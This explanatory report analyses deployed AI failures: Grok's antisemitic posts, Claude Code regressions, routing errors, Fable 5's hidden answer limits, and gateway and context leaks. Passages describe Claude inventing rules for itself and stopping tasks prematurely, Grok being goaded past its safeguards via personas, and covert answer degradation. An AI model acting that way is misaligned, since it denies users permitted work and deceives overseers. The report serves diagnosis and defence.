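Part of this explanation is well supported. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes how neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik et al., 2026), a study of about 1.1 million posts from Grok threads, found that users often got past Grok's safeguards just by giving it a persona or having it match their tone.

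But Engadget reports that some of the replies with Nazi references came without any prompting. The historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. His objection is strongest against Musk, who had said on 9 July that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". The unprompted replies don't necessarily contradict xAI's explanation that old instructions caused the behaviour, since an instruction to be blunt and engaging could produce an offensive reply in a harmless thread.

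The timing is a bigger problem for xAI's explanation. *Did You Try 'Improved' Grok?* (Amin, 2025) reported that Grok had blamed "Jewish execs" at 8:26 a.m. Indian time on 7 July, about 27 hours before the update that xAI blames. According to the Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade*, a user asked whether "a particular group" ran Hollywood and injected subversive themes, and Grok answered with the old trope about Jewish executives. The question was leading, but the later update cannot have caused the answer. eWeek notes that in June Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic. Something may have changed before 7 July, and the deliberate weekend edit is the most obvious candidate, but two replies are thin evidence.

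A replay experiment could separate the explanations. xAI would run the version of Grok that was live on 8 July on many threads, with and without the deprecated lines, and count the offensive replies:

| Main cause | Old lines, extremist thread | Old lines, harmless thread | No old lines, harmless thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok echoed its users | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
| The old lines were enough by themselves | Often | Often | Rarely |
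| The old lines were not needed | Often | Often | Often |

If the last row was right, another run without the weekend edit would show whether that edit or the weights were responsible. xAI's ablations were presumably similar to part of this experiment, but its statement gives no rates.

Outsiders can run some tests of prompt changes themselves. *The New York Times* put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using the system prompts that xAI had applied on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. When asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the May prompt and named the left under the July one. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half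 the questions and left on about a third. The results show that prompt edits can move Grok's answers a good deal, though not always in the intended direction. The test did not cover the threads of 8 July.

Complete, timestamped copies of those threads would also help. If Grok's replies were often the first hateful posts in their threads, Grok was doing more than echoing other posts. If offensive replies became common only after 11 p.m. on 7 July, that would support xAI's account of the trigger. Migliarini and colleagues collected timestamped threads from March to October 2025. But they distribute post identifiers, which other researchers must use to retrieve the posts from X, and this does not work for deleted posts, which include many of the worst replies.

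The model's weights probably contributed as well. xAI blamed the prompt rather than the underlying model. On 12 July, however, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). Both statements can be true if the deprecated lines triggered a tendency the model had learned in training. In that case, deleting the lines removed the trigger but left another contributing cause in place.

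### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's April 2026 post-mortem describes a loss of quality rather than dangerous content, but it explains the mechanism in far more detail than xAI did. Claude Code is an agent that reads, writes and runs software for programmers. For weeks, some of them complained that it had got worse. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

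| Change | Live in 2026 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning cleared on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort did slightly worse but was much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default and told users why. Users could switch back, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. After more complaints, Anthropic made the higher setting the default again and called the change "the wrong tradeoff". Like OpenAI with its Luna update, Anthropic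 knew the change had a drawback, but it misjudged how much its users would mind.

The second change was an actual fault. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so the reasons for earlier edits and tool calls are available on later turns. To avoid processing the whole history again on each turn, the system caches a processed copy, which it discards after a period of inactivity. The next message then uses much more of the user's allowance. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave the extreme case of a user with 900,000 tokens of context who returns after an hour and uses up a significant share of their allowance on one message.

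Anthropic therefore decided to clear old reasoning once when a session had been idle for more than an hour, then let it accumulate as usual. But the software cleared it again on every later turn. Five turns after the break, the model had only the most recent block of reasoning, when it should have had the reasoning from all five turns. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning behind that step disappeared.

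Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices. Each clearing also changed the history, which made the cached copy useless. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their limits unusually fast.

In a pharmacy, the same fault could harm a customer. Suppose the assistant has worked out that a customer should avoid ibuprofen because of her blood pressure tablets, and has ordered paracetamol instead. She comes back after lunch and asks for something cheaper. The history still includes the order but not the reason for it, so ibuprofen may look like a sensible substitute.

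The third change was an edit to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so Anthropic told it to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing showed no decline. During the investigation, the company removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not explain the drop, but a plausible reason is that the text between tool calls also serves as the model's notes for the next step.

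A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose a test has 500 tasks and the model passes 70% of them. If the runs with the old and new prompts are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.029$$

or 2.9 percentage points, so a true drop of three points looks much like chance. It would take nearly 1,900 tasks to make the drop twice the standard error, although comparing results task by task can reduce that number. Anthropic published neither the size of its test nor its margin of error, so the 3% is itself somewhat uncertain.

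### Why every check missed the clearing bug

The faulty code passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and automated verification, and Anthropic's own staff used it without catching the fault. Anthropic does not explain separately why each check missed the fault, but its description suggests where each one fell short.

The bug arose from the interaction between Claude Code's context handling, Anthropic's API and the model's extended reasoning. To catch it, a reviewer who saw only the changed code would have needed to know how the other parts handled the instruction to clear. Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty change along with the other relevant code. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that missing context was part of the problem. However, this was a single retrospective trial, run when people already knew there was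 a bug, so it is weak evidence of how often such a review would succeed.

Unit tests check small pieces of code separately, and each piece may have done what its author expected. An end-to-end test runs the whole product, but this bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour and then received more than one message. A test that resumed a session and checked only one reply would have shown the intended behaviour.

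Anthropic staff used Claude Code every day, but often in a different version from the public one. An internal experiment with message queuing made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The bug also failed silently, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

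### Why three changes looked like random decline

The three changes affected different users at different times, so two users could give conflicting reports that were both accurate. A programmer who had set the effort level by hand would not have noticed the first change, and one who never left a session idle would have avoided the second. Someone who used Claude Code on 8 April might have encountered only the clearing bug, and on 12 April none of the three changes was live. Anthropic writes that the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

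Such faults are hard to see in averages. If a bug lowers the success rate by 20 points in one session out of ten, the overall rate falls by only two points. Comparing long-idle sessions with others would have shown Anthropic a much larger difference, but someone first has to suspect that idle time matters. Records kept by users can also help. Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 of her session files and 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from reading code before acting to editing it straight away. InfoQ judges that her findings fit the three causes, though the post-mortem does not confirm all of them.

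The post-mortem also leaves Anthropic's motive unclear. In the summary, Anthropic says it cleared old reasoning to reduce delays, but in the detailed explanation it mentions reducing the user's cost. A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic mainly wanted to save money on idle sessions. Outsiders can't determine the motive, but it doesn't affect the diagnosis of the bug.

### What the remedies can catch

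After the May episode, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. In February, xAI had removed a bad instruction after users exposed it. Exposure was less effective in July, when journalists wrote about the "politically incorrect" instruction before the worst posts appeared but did not prevent them. The programmer Simon Willison then pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about being unafraid to offend, which xAI blamed for the behaviour, appears nowhere in the history of its published prompts. xAI was publishing the prompts by hand, and Willison recommended automating the process.

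Even automatic publication may not be enough. xAI lists its prompt collection as written in Jinja, a language for templates that other software fills in. If that software can add old instructions, the public file can look harmless while the model receives a different prompt. A log of the full prompt the model received would have shown the July lines, and an alert on any unapproved difference could have exposed them before users noticed.

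Requiring approval for prompt edits addresses the February case directly. By May xAI had a review process, but someone bypassed it, so the rule also needed a technical lock to stop unreviewed prompts from going live. The company promised further checks and a 24-hour monitoring team. After the July posts, 16 members of Congress asked xAI which checks it had put in place (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025). Those checks may not have covered the July change, which was a code update that a reviewer of prompt edits might never have seen. Approval also depends on the quality of the testing behind it, since Anthropic's length limit caused a decline even after weeks of tests.

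Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep removing lines one at a time to measure their effect. Removing single lines found the harmful ones at both companies, but it can mislead when lines interact. If either of two lines is enough to cause a problem, removing one changes nothing, so neither seems responsible. If the problem needs both lines, removing either one fixes it, and an engineer may blame whichever line they tried first. Anthropic says the length limit caused damage in combination with other prompt changes.

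Testing pairs of lines would catch more problems but require many more runs. A prompt with 40 lines has 40 single removals but $\frac{40 \times 39}{2} = 780$ pairs, each of which needs repeated runs. *Instruction Bleed* calculates that OpenClaw, an agent system with more than 10,000 add-on skills written by its users, has more than 50 million pairs of skills. It recommends testing a sample of pairs, with more attention to those that seem likely to interfere with each other.

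For any change that might make Claude less capable, Anthropic also plans gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which the change runs for a while before it is released more widely. Gradual release limits how many people a fault can reach and leaves a group of users on the old version for comparison. It would probably have helped with the clearing bug if the trial had lasted long enough for sessions to go idle and someone had compared those sessions separately. Gradual release offers less protection when a bot posts in public. If xAI had applied the July update to only 1% of Grok's replies, Grok would have made far fewer antisemitic posts, but a screenshot of one could still have reached millions of people.

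## Developers' post-mortems: requests sent to the wrong model or server

An AI service with sound model weights and the right instructions can still give a bad answer if it sends a request to the wrong model or server. Large services route requests partly to save money, since a small model can answer a question about opening hours for a fraction of what a large one costs. They also send very long texts to servers set up for them, hard questions to models that reason for longer, and risky questions to models with stricter safeguards. When one group of servers is busy, they send requests to others with spare capacity.

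Each of these decisions can go wrong. At the invented pharmacy, the failures might look like this:

| Failure | At the pharmacy | What the customer notices |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong server pool | A short question goes to servers set up for hundred-page medical records | A slightly worse answer, if anything |
| Wrong model | A question about drug interactions goes to the model meant for opening hours | A quick, fluent, shallow answer |
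| Fallback with weaker safeguards | The main model is overloaded, and a substitute answers without the dose check | Nothing |
| Sensitive conversation not passed on | A customer in despair keeps talking to the ordinary model | A reply that misses how serious things are |

A fallback can weaken safeguards even when the substitute is a good model, because some protections are built into the product rather than the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its restricted twin, Mythos 5, reports that the new model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Changes to the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, largely fixed this. But a business that uses the model through Anthropic's API writes its own system prompt, so it doesn't get the fix automatically. If the pharmacy's fallback calls the same model through a different product, the customer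 may still lose a protection.

### Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an error that sent requests to the wrong servers, in more technical detail than the company usually publishes. In August 2025, Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Sonnet 4 that could read up to a million tokens at once. On 5 August, some ordinary, short requests to Sonnet 4 started going to those servers, and the answers got worse. Anthropic does not explain why a server configured for long texts handles short ones badly.

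At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-text pool. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The share was far lower for customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

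About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The share of misrouted requests could be much smaller, because a programmer sends many messages. Some users were affected more than others because Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning that once a server has answered a request, follow-ups tend to go to the same server. Services often do this because a server that has already processed a conversation can continue it with less computation.

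An invented example shows how much stickiness matters. Suppose 1,000 users send 50 requests each, and 0.8% of the 50,000 requests, or 400, go to the wrong pool. If the router chooses independently each time, about 331 users get at least one bad routing ($1 - 0.992^{50} \approx 0.33$), and most of them get only one. If the router never changes its first choice, eight users have all 50 requests sent to the wrong server, and the other 992 have none. Those eight will say that the model has become useless, and the other users will be puzzled by their complaints. Anthropic's case lay between these extremes.

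Anthropic corrected the routing logic on 4 September. It finished rolling out the fix to its own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September, and to Bedrock by 18 September.

### Three faults, one complaint

Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic began investigating only late in the month, when the reports had become frequent and persistent. By then two more faults had appeared, both in the step that generates tokens. A misconfiguration of TPU servers on 25 August occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so a few English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters. New code for choosing tokens, deployed at about the same time, exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token.

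The two faults were unrelated to routing, but they made the routing error harder to find. Someone using Sonnet 4 on 30 August could have been sent to the wrong server pool, received stray characters in a response, or both, while a colleague on another platform saw nothing unusual. The compiler bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. Anthropic wrote that the combined effect "looked like random, inconsistent degradation."

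The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* reports that some users suspected Anthropic of deliberately throttling Claude, some suspected it had switched to a cheaper, compressed version, and others blamed the complainers' own long conversations and messy code. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't check this from the answers they receive, which may be why the same suspicion returned in April 2026, during the Claude Code faults. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that users again believed the company was rationing computing power, and that Anthropic again denied it.

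The company's tests did not detect the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and can still complete a test task correctly. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read, and complaints on social media did not identify the server involved. When complaints spiked on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine.

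Benchmarks can also miss routing errors if engineers send the test questions directly to a properly configured server, because the questions never pass through the faulty router. Anthropic now promises to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and gives the load-balancing error as an example of what these should catch.

Some engineers thought that the remedy relied too much on such evaluations. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who noticed an apparent lack of unit tests. He was writing about the compiler bug, but his objection arguably applies even better to routing. Engineers can test a router by sending it a short request and checking which pool receives it. This test has a definite right answer, so nobody has to judge whether Claude's prose has got worse.

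### How an average hides a bad server pool

Suppose 2% of the pharmacy's answers are bad on the right servers and 20% on the wrong ones, a tenfold difference. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall rate is

$$0.992 \times 2\% + 0.008 \times 20\% = 2.144\%$$

The pharmacy's staff want to compare a sample of answers from before the fault with a sample from after it. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of answers they need in each sample is approximately

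$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a small difference takes a very large sample to detect.

| Comparison | Rates | Answers per group |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after, with 0.8% misrouted | 2% and 2.144% | about 153,600 |
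| Before and after, with 16% misrouted | 2% and 4.88% | about 625 |
| Right pool and wrong pool | 2% and 20% | about 44 |

Staff would have to grade more than 300,000 answers to find the fault from the overall rate, but fewer than 100 if the log records which pool produced each answer. The second figure is a little low, because the formula is only rough for small counts and staff would expect less than one bad answer in a sample of 44 from the right pool. Finding 44 misrouted requests would also require searching about 5,500 requests, which a computer can do in moments.

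The middle row may explain why complaints about Claude grew so much at the end of August. Only the share of misrouted requests changes in the example, and that is enough to make a nearly undetectable fault obvious.

To be useful, the log has to record which server answered each request, since it may differ from the one the router selected. The log also has to record the length of each request. A long-text pool normally receives longer and probably harder questions, so a higher failure rate there might be normal. The fair comparison is between short requests in both pools.

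### The GPT-5 switcher

OpenAI had a different routing failure the same month, in the router that chose between GPT-5's fast model and its reasoning model. On 8 August 2025, the day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the automatic switcher had been out of service for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He added that OpenAI was adjusting how the router chose a model and would show users more clearly which model was answering.

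Altman was describing two problems that need different repairs. An outage can disable even a router that chooses models well, and engineers repair it by restoring the service. A badly placed decision boundary sends hard questions to the fast model while the system is running normally, so outage alarms won't detect it. A user who got a poor answer on launch day could not tell which problem had caused it, or even whether the answer came from the model OpenAI was advertising.

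In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free and Go plans to a reasoning model, so they got a fast model unless they picked the reasoning model themselves. This removes one source of routing errors, but someone who asks a hard medical question and doesn't know the setting exists gets the fast model every time.

### Moving a sensitive conversation to a safer model

In September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would use routing for safety rather than to reduce cost. When ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress, the router passes the conversation to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user selected. OpenAI argued that its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to persuade to break them. Later that month, after users noticed the switching and complained, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the router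 chooses a model for each message and that ChatGPT will name the active model if asked.

The safeguard's effectiveness is limited by the accuracy of its detector. Suppose the pharmacy handles 20,000 conversations a day, and in 20 of them the customer is in danger. A detector that recognises 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others will send the safer model 18 customers who need it and about 200 who don't, and will miss two who do. The pharmacy can lower the detector's threshold to catch one of those two, but hundreds more customers may then be sent to the safer model just for asking about sleeping tablets.

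Deciding message by message can miss risks that only the earlier conversation reveals. Suppose a customer tells a pharmacy's chatbot in the morning that she can't see the point of anything any more, and twenty messages later asks how many tablets are in the large pack. The question is ordinary for a pharmacy and alarming only because of what she said earlier. A detector that reads one message at a time will probably let it through. One that reads the whole conversation costs more to run and can react to a dark joke from hours earlier. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

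A model that is safer on average also has to be safer for the particular customer who is switched to it. By OpenAI's own measurement, the October 2025 update it prepared with mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory replies. But an average over many conversations is weak evidence about how a switch affects someone who has spent an hour with one assistant and suddenly gets another with a different manner. To find out whether switching helps, OpenAI would have to compare similar conversations with and without the switch, which is ethically awkward when the people in them may be in danger.

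### Fable 5: visible fallbacks and hidden limits

Anthropic uses routing to keep dangerous capabilities away from most users. Fable 5, released in June 2026, has the same weights as Mythos 5, a version for a small number of vetted partners, but they differ in their classifiers. When Fable 5's classifiers detect certain topics in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model by training another on its answers, Fable 5 does not reply. In Anthropic's apps, the latest Opus model (then Opus 4.8) answers instead, and the app notifies the user. In the API, Anthropic blocks the request and returns a reason unless the customer has chosen automatic fallback.

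According to the original text of the system card, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic's initial safeguards against work on frontier language models would limit Fable 5's effectiveness instead of handing the request to another model, and would "not be visible to the user". The methods were changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction) and fine-tuning a small set of extra weights. The restricted work included pipelines for a model's first broad training, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design.

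Anthropic estimated that this would involve about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026). In the pharmacy example, even if every one of those answers had been bad, the overall rate of bad answers would have risen only from 2% to 2.03%, so no customer could have found this by watching averages. People learned of it because Anthropic had described it in a 319-page document.

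After an outcry, Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), and warned that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers. Willison reports that flagged requests now fall back visibly to an Opus model, as they do for cybersecurity and biology.

The hidden limits were a deliberate policy, so applying them was a routing error only if the classifier misjudged the request. Classifiers do make mistakes, and a student building a small language model for a course could have triggered the same safeguard and received subtly worse code without being told. She would probably have blamed the model or herself. With a visible fallback, the same mistake would only have been annoying, because she could have noticed it and complained or gone elsewhere.

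Visible mistakes were common at launch. Silicon Canals reports that Fable 5's biology classifiers sent routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines, prions and cancer to Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early Anthropic data showing no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. That figure includes people who never ask about biology, so a cancer researcher could have seen fallbacks far more often.

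Fallbacks also make published test scores harder to interpret. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 came first on one well-known index when Opus 4.8 answered the prompts that Fable had refused. Where testers counted the refusals as failures, Fable's standing dropped significantly. A pharmacy that chooses Fable 5 for its score is relying on a result from a particular mix of the two models. Opus 4.8, the weaker model, may answer a larger share of the pharmacy's medical questions than it did of the test questions.

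By November 2026 the mix of models had changed. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 passes blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic measured about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 and says the safeguards are just as robust. Outsiders can confirm the drop in blocks from their own use more easily than they can confirm the robustness, since weaker safeguards would also block fewer requests.

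The two days of hidden limits continued to affect how people interpreted Claude's mistakes. In late November 2026, users accused Anthropic of training Claude to sabotage their work in AI research and other fields. Edwin Arbus, of the company's communications team, denied it, according to RBC-Ukraine. He said that Anthropic does not degrade answers about AI research when serving them, and that the one exception, the first two days of Fable 5, was a mistake. He also said that some critics were relying on the outdated system card.

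Arbus acknowledged two other causes of poor results. Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's research abilities that could speed up AI development considerably, and Claude was sometimes overcautious because it made up rules for itself during long tasks and then followed them too strictly. Premature stopping may have nothing to do with routing. In Anthropic's own tests on open-ended research tasks, Mythos 5.2, the unrestricted version of Fable 5.2, stopped without running the experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions.

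Any of these causes can leave a user with an unfinished experiment, and questioning Claude will not reveal which one was responsible. Drew Breunig, a software founder cited by RBC-Ukraine, points out that the model nearly always apologises after a failed session, even when its decision was right, so a confession of sabotage is very weak evidence. Arbus asked users to send their session identifiers, which let Anthropic look up what happened. Users still have to trust the company's reading of its own records, which is harder after an operator has secretly degraded answers.

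### Silent failures between the application and the model

Many businesses connect their applications to several model providers through a gateway, software that chooses a provider for each request and switches to another if the first one fails. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) catalogues faults in such gateways by the layer where they begin and by whether they are loud or silent. The layers are the network, the streaming of answers, the state of the conversation, the model's behaviour, and the control of costs and limits. A fault is loud if it produces an error or a crash, and silent otherwise.

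The catalogue has only five entries, of which two are silent. One of these is a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two simultaneous processes finishes first. A pharmacy customer might send "I'm allergic to penicillin" and, a second later, "What can I take for a bad throat?" The steps are as follows:

1. Two processes start, one for each message, and both read the same stored history.
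2. Each adds its own message to its own copy and waits for the model to answer.
3. The process with the allergy message finishes first and saves its copy.
4. The process with the throat question finishes second and saves its copy over the first.

The allergy is now missing from the record, so the next answer may recommend penicillin. Every request returned a success code, and each answer was reasonable given what the model had received.

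Pandey and Singh found this fault while testing how well conversations continue after a switch between providers. Their continuity score was nearly perfect with five simultaneous sessions but fell to about 28% with 100. Some requests also contained fragments of other people's conversations, so the fault could also cause context data leakage. The race arose in their own test software, with a simulated provider and no real customers. They argue that any gateway that stores conversations without locking them could have the same fault. That is correct as a matter of design, but the test doesn't show how many gateways have it.

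The other silent failure comes from a public bug report about LiteLLM, a widely used gateway. When a model calls several tools at once, the calls arrive in pieces, each with a number showing which call it belongs to. For models hosted with the program Ollama, the gateway numbered every piece zero. The receiving software then joined the instructions for separate tools into a single malformed text and saved it to the history. An error appeared only on the next turn, when the application sent the damaged history back, and it looked like a network problem. If the pharmacy's assistant had tried to cancel one prescription and order another, the two instructions would have merged into text that no ordering system could read.

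The authors conclude that the most serious gateway failures are silent and that detecting them requires continuous checks of what the answers mean. The evidence is thin. The catalogue does not measure severity or count affected users, and it contains more loud faults than silent ones. The authors explain that silent faults are less likely to be reported. That is plausible, but they could give the same explanation if silent faults were rare. They also write that no layer is exclusively loud or silent, but every layer with an entry in their grid has only one kind of fault. Both authors work at Metriqual, which builds gateways and so has an interest in persuading customers that ordinary monitoring is not enough.

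Simpler checks would also have found both silent faults. A gateway can raise an alarm if the number of messages a customer has sent differs from the number in the stored history, and it can verify that every tool call is well-formed before saving it. Neither check requires interpreting the conversation. Checks of meaning are more useful for faults like Anthropic's misrouted requests, where the software delivered every message intact and only the quality of the answers suffered. Even in that case, recording which server pool handled each request would have taken less work.

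### Lower quality or harm to people

On the published evidence, all of these routing failures lowered quality, but none is known to have injured anyone. Anthropic's misrouting in 2025 produced worse answers and code, and the GPT-5 switcher made the new model seem less intelligent for part of a day. Fable 5's classifiers gave people a weaker model than they had chosen. Its hidden limits were worse in one respect, because users could have wasted work without learning why. The documented complaint about them concerns deception and lost effort. The two silent gateway faults are known from a test and a bug report, and neither identifies anyone who was harmed.

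The absence of known victims is weaker evidence of harmlessness for routing errors than for most faults, because the harm is hard to trace. Some of the many Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers were probably about medicines, debts or legal deadlines. A person who acted on a worse answer had no reason to suspect a load balancer, and Anthropic's engineers, who could see the routing, often could not see the conversation.

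Routing errors are most likely to cause harm when the system fails to transfer a vulnerable person's conversation to a safer model. Even if such a conversation ends badly, it is difficult to show that routing contributed. An investigator would need to know how the detector scored each message and which model answered it, and then run the same conversation through the safer model many times to see whether its replies were better.

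## Security reports: private data leaking through the model's context

An accurate answer from the right model on the right server can still harm someone if it reveals private data to the wrong person. Evidence on such leaks comes mostly from companies' security notices and from researchers who look for weaknesses in widely used products.

### Why the context is a weak point

At the invented pharmacy, the context may include a customer's prescription record, a supplier's leaflet and an internal note about a recalled batch. Each item has an owner and a list of people who may read it, and a database can enforce that list whenever someone requests a record. In the context, the items become one sequence of tokens, and the model can use any of them anywhere in its answer.

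The pharmacy can add "never reveal internal notes" to the system prompt, but that line is just more text that changes how likely the model is to produce each token. The model will usually comply, but access control has to work every time, including when a customer asks the same thing in twenty different ways.

A context leak differs from a model reciting its training data. Recited text is encoded in the model's weights, so any user may receive it, even in a new conversation, and deleting the original document does not remove it. A context leak can happen only if the software adds the private item to that request. To tell the two apart, investigators can remove the item from the context and repeat the question many times. If the private details stop appearing, they almost certainly came from the context. If they still appear, the model either learned them in training or can guess them.

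Private data reaches the wrong person mainly through cache or session faults, retrieval that ignores permissions or labels, text planted by an outsider, and stored memory that comes up in the wrong setting.

### One customer's data served to another

An early example is the ChatGPT fault of March 2023, which OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains in detail. OpenAI kept copies of user information in a cache, a fast store that saves the server from querying the main database each time. The server reached the cache through a pool of shared connections, and a bug in an open-source library could mix up the replies:

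1. The server asks for Anna's data over one of the connections.
2. Something cancels the request before the server collects the reply.
3. The connection returns to the pool with Anna's reply still waiting in it.
4. The server uses the same connection to ask for Ben's data and collects Anna's.

The leftover reply was usually the wrong type of data and caused an error, but sometimes the type matched and the server accepted another person's data as valid. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that caused many more cancellations, and some users saw the titles of a stranger's chats. The fault may also have exposed the names, addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in a nine-hour window. OpenAI believes that extremely few of them had their data seen, because another subscriber had to open a particular page or e-mail to see it.

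This was only partly context data leakage. The chat titles came from users' conversations, but the payment details had never been part of a model's input, and the wrong data reached the screen without passing through a model. The case matters because AI systems often assemble their context from similar stores. If the server had been fetching chat history for a prompt, the model might have worked Anna's details into a fluent answer to Ben, who would have had more trouble recognising them as someone else's. Pandey and Singh's gateway test came close to this, with requests that contained fragments of other people's conversations.

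The system lacked a check that each record belonged to the person requesting it, which OpenAI added afterwards. In a log, the fault would appear as a mismatch between the requester and the record's owner. A sudden rise in server errors is a less direct sign, since most of the mix-ups produced visible errors. OpenAI had to combine several data sources to identify the affected users and then improved its logging, which suggests that the original logs did not record the mismatch clearly.

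In May 2025, Asana, which makes project-management software, released a server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI products to other software. According to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*, the server let products such as ChatGPT and Copilot query a company's project data. A flaw in the server's logic could expose one customer's data to another, so the data could enter other companies' AI tools. BeyondMachines' *Asana reports logic flaw in AI integration feature exposing customer data* reports that the flaw was present from the release on 1 May, that Asana discovered it on 4 June, and that it affected about 1,000 customers.

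To keep customers' data separate and prevent this, Asana's server needed to check that the organisation making a request owned every record in the reply. If Asana logged the identifiers of the requesting organisation and each record's owner, it could also use them to find past violations. UpGuard reports that customers could request logs and metadata to find out whether cross-account exposure had occurred.

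Those logs cover only part of the path, because an assistant with a competitor's deadline in its context may paraphrase it in a report that gives no source. SANS's *NewsBites* (2025) therefore advised customers to review AI-generated summaries and answers as well as access logs. Asana informed customers on 16 June, according to Mashable's *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025), more than six weeks after the release. Its notice asked them to report any data that was not theirs and told them to delete it immediately. A customer who deletes the data before reporting it may destroy the best evidence of what leaked.

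### Retrieval that ignores permissions or labels

An assistant that answers questions about a company's files first searches for relevant passages and copies them into the context. Relevance depends on the question, not on who is asking, so the software also has to check permissions. If $R(q)$ is the set of documents relevant to question $q$, and $A(d)$ is the set of people who may read document $d$, the context for user $u$ should contain only

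$$C(u,q) = \{\, d \in R(q) : u \in A(d) \,\}$$

Some companies also restrict which files software may process. Telkom University's *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* explains that a Microsoft 365 administrator can stop Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams, from processing any e-mail or document labelled "Confidential". Employees may still read the labelled e-mails themselves.

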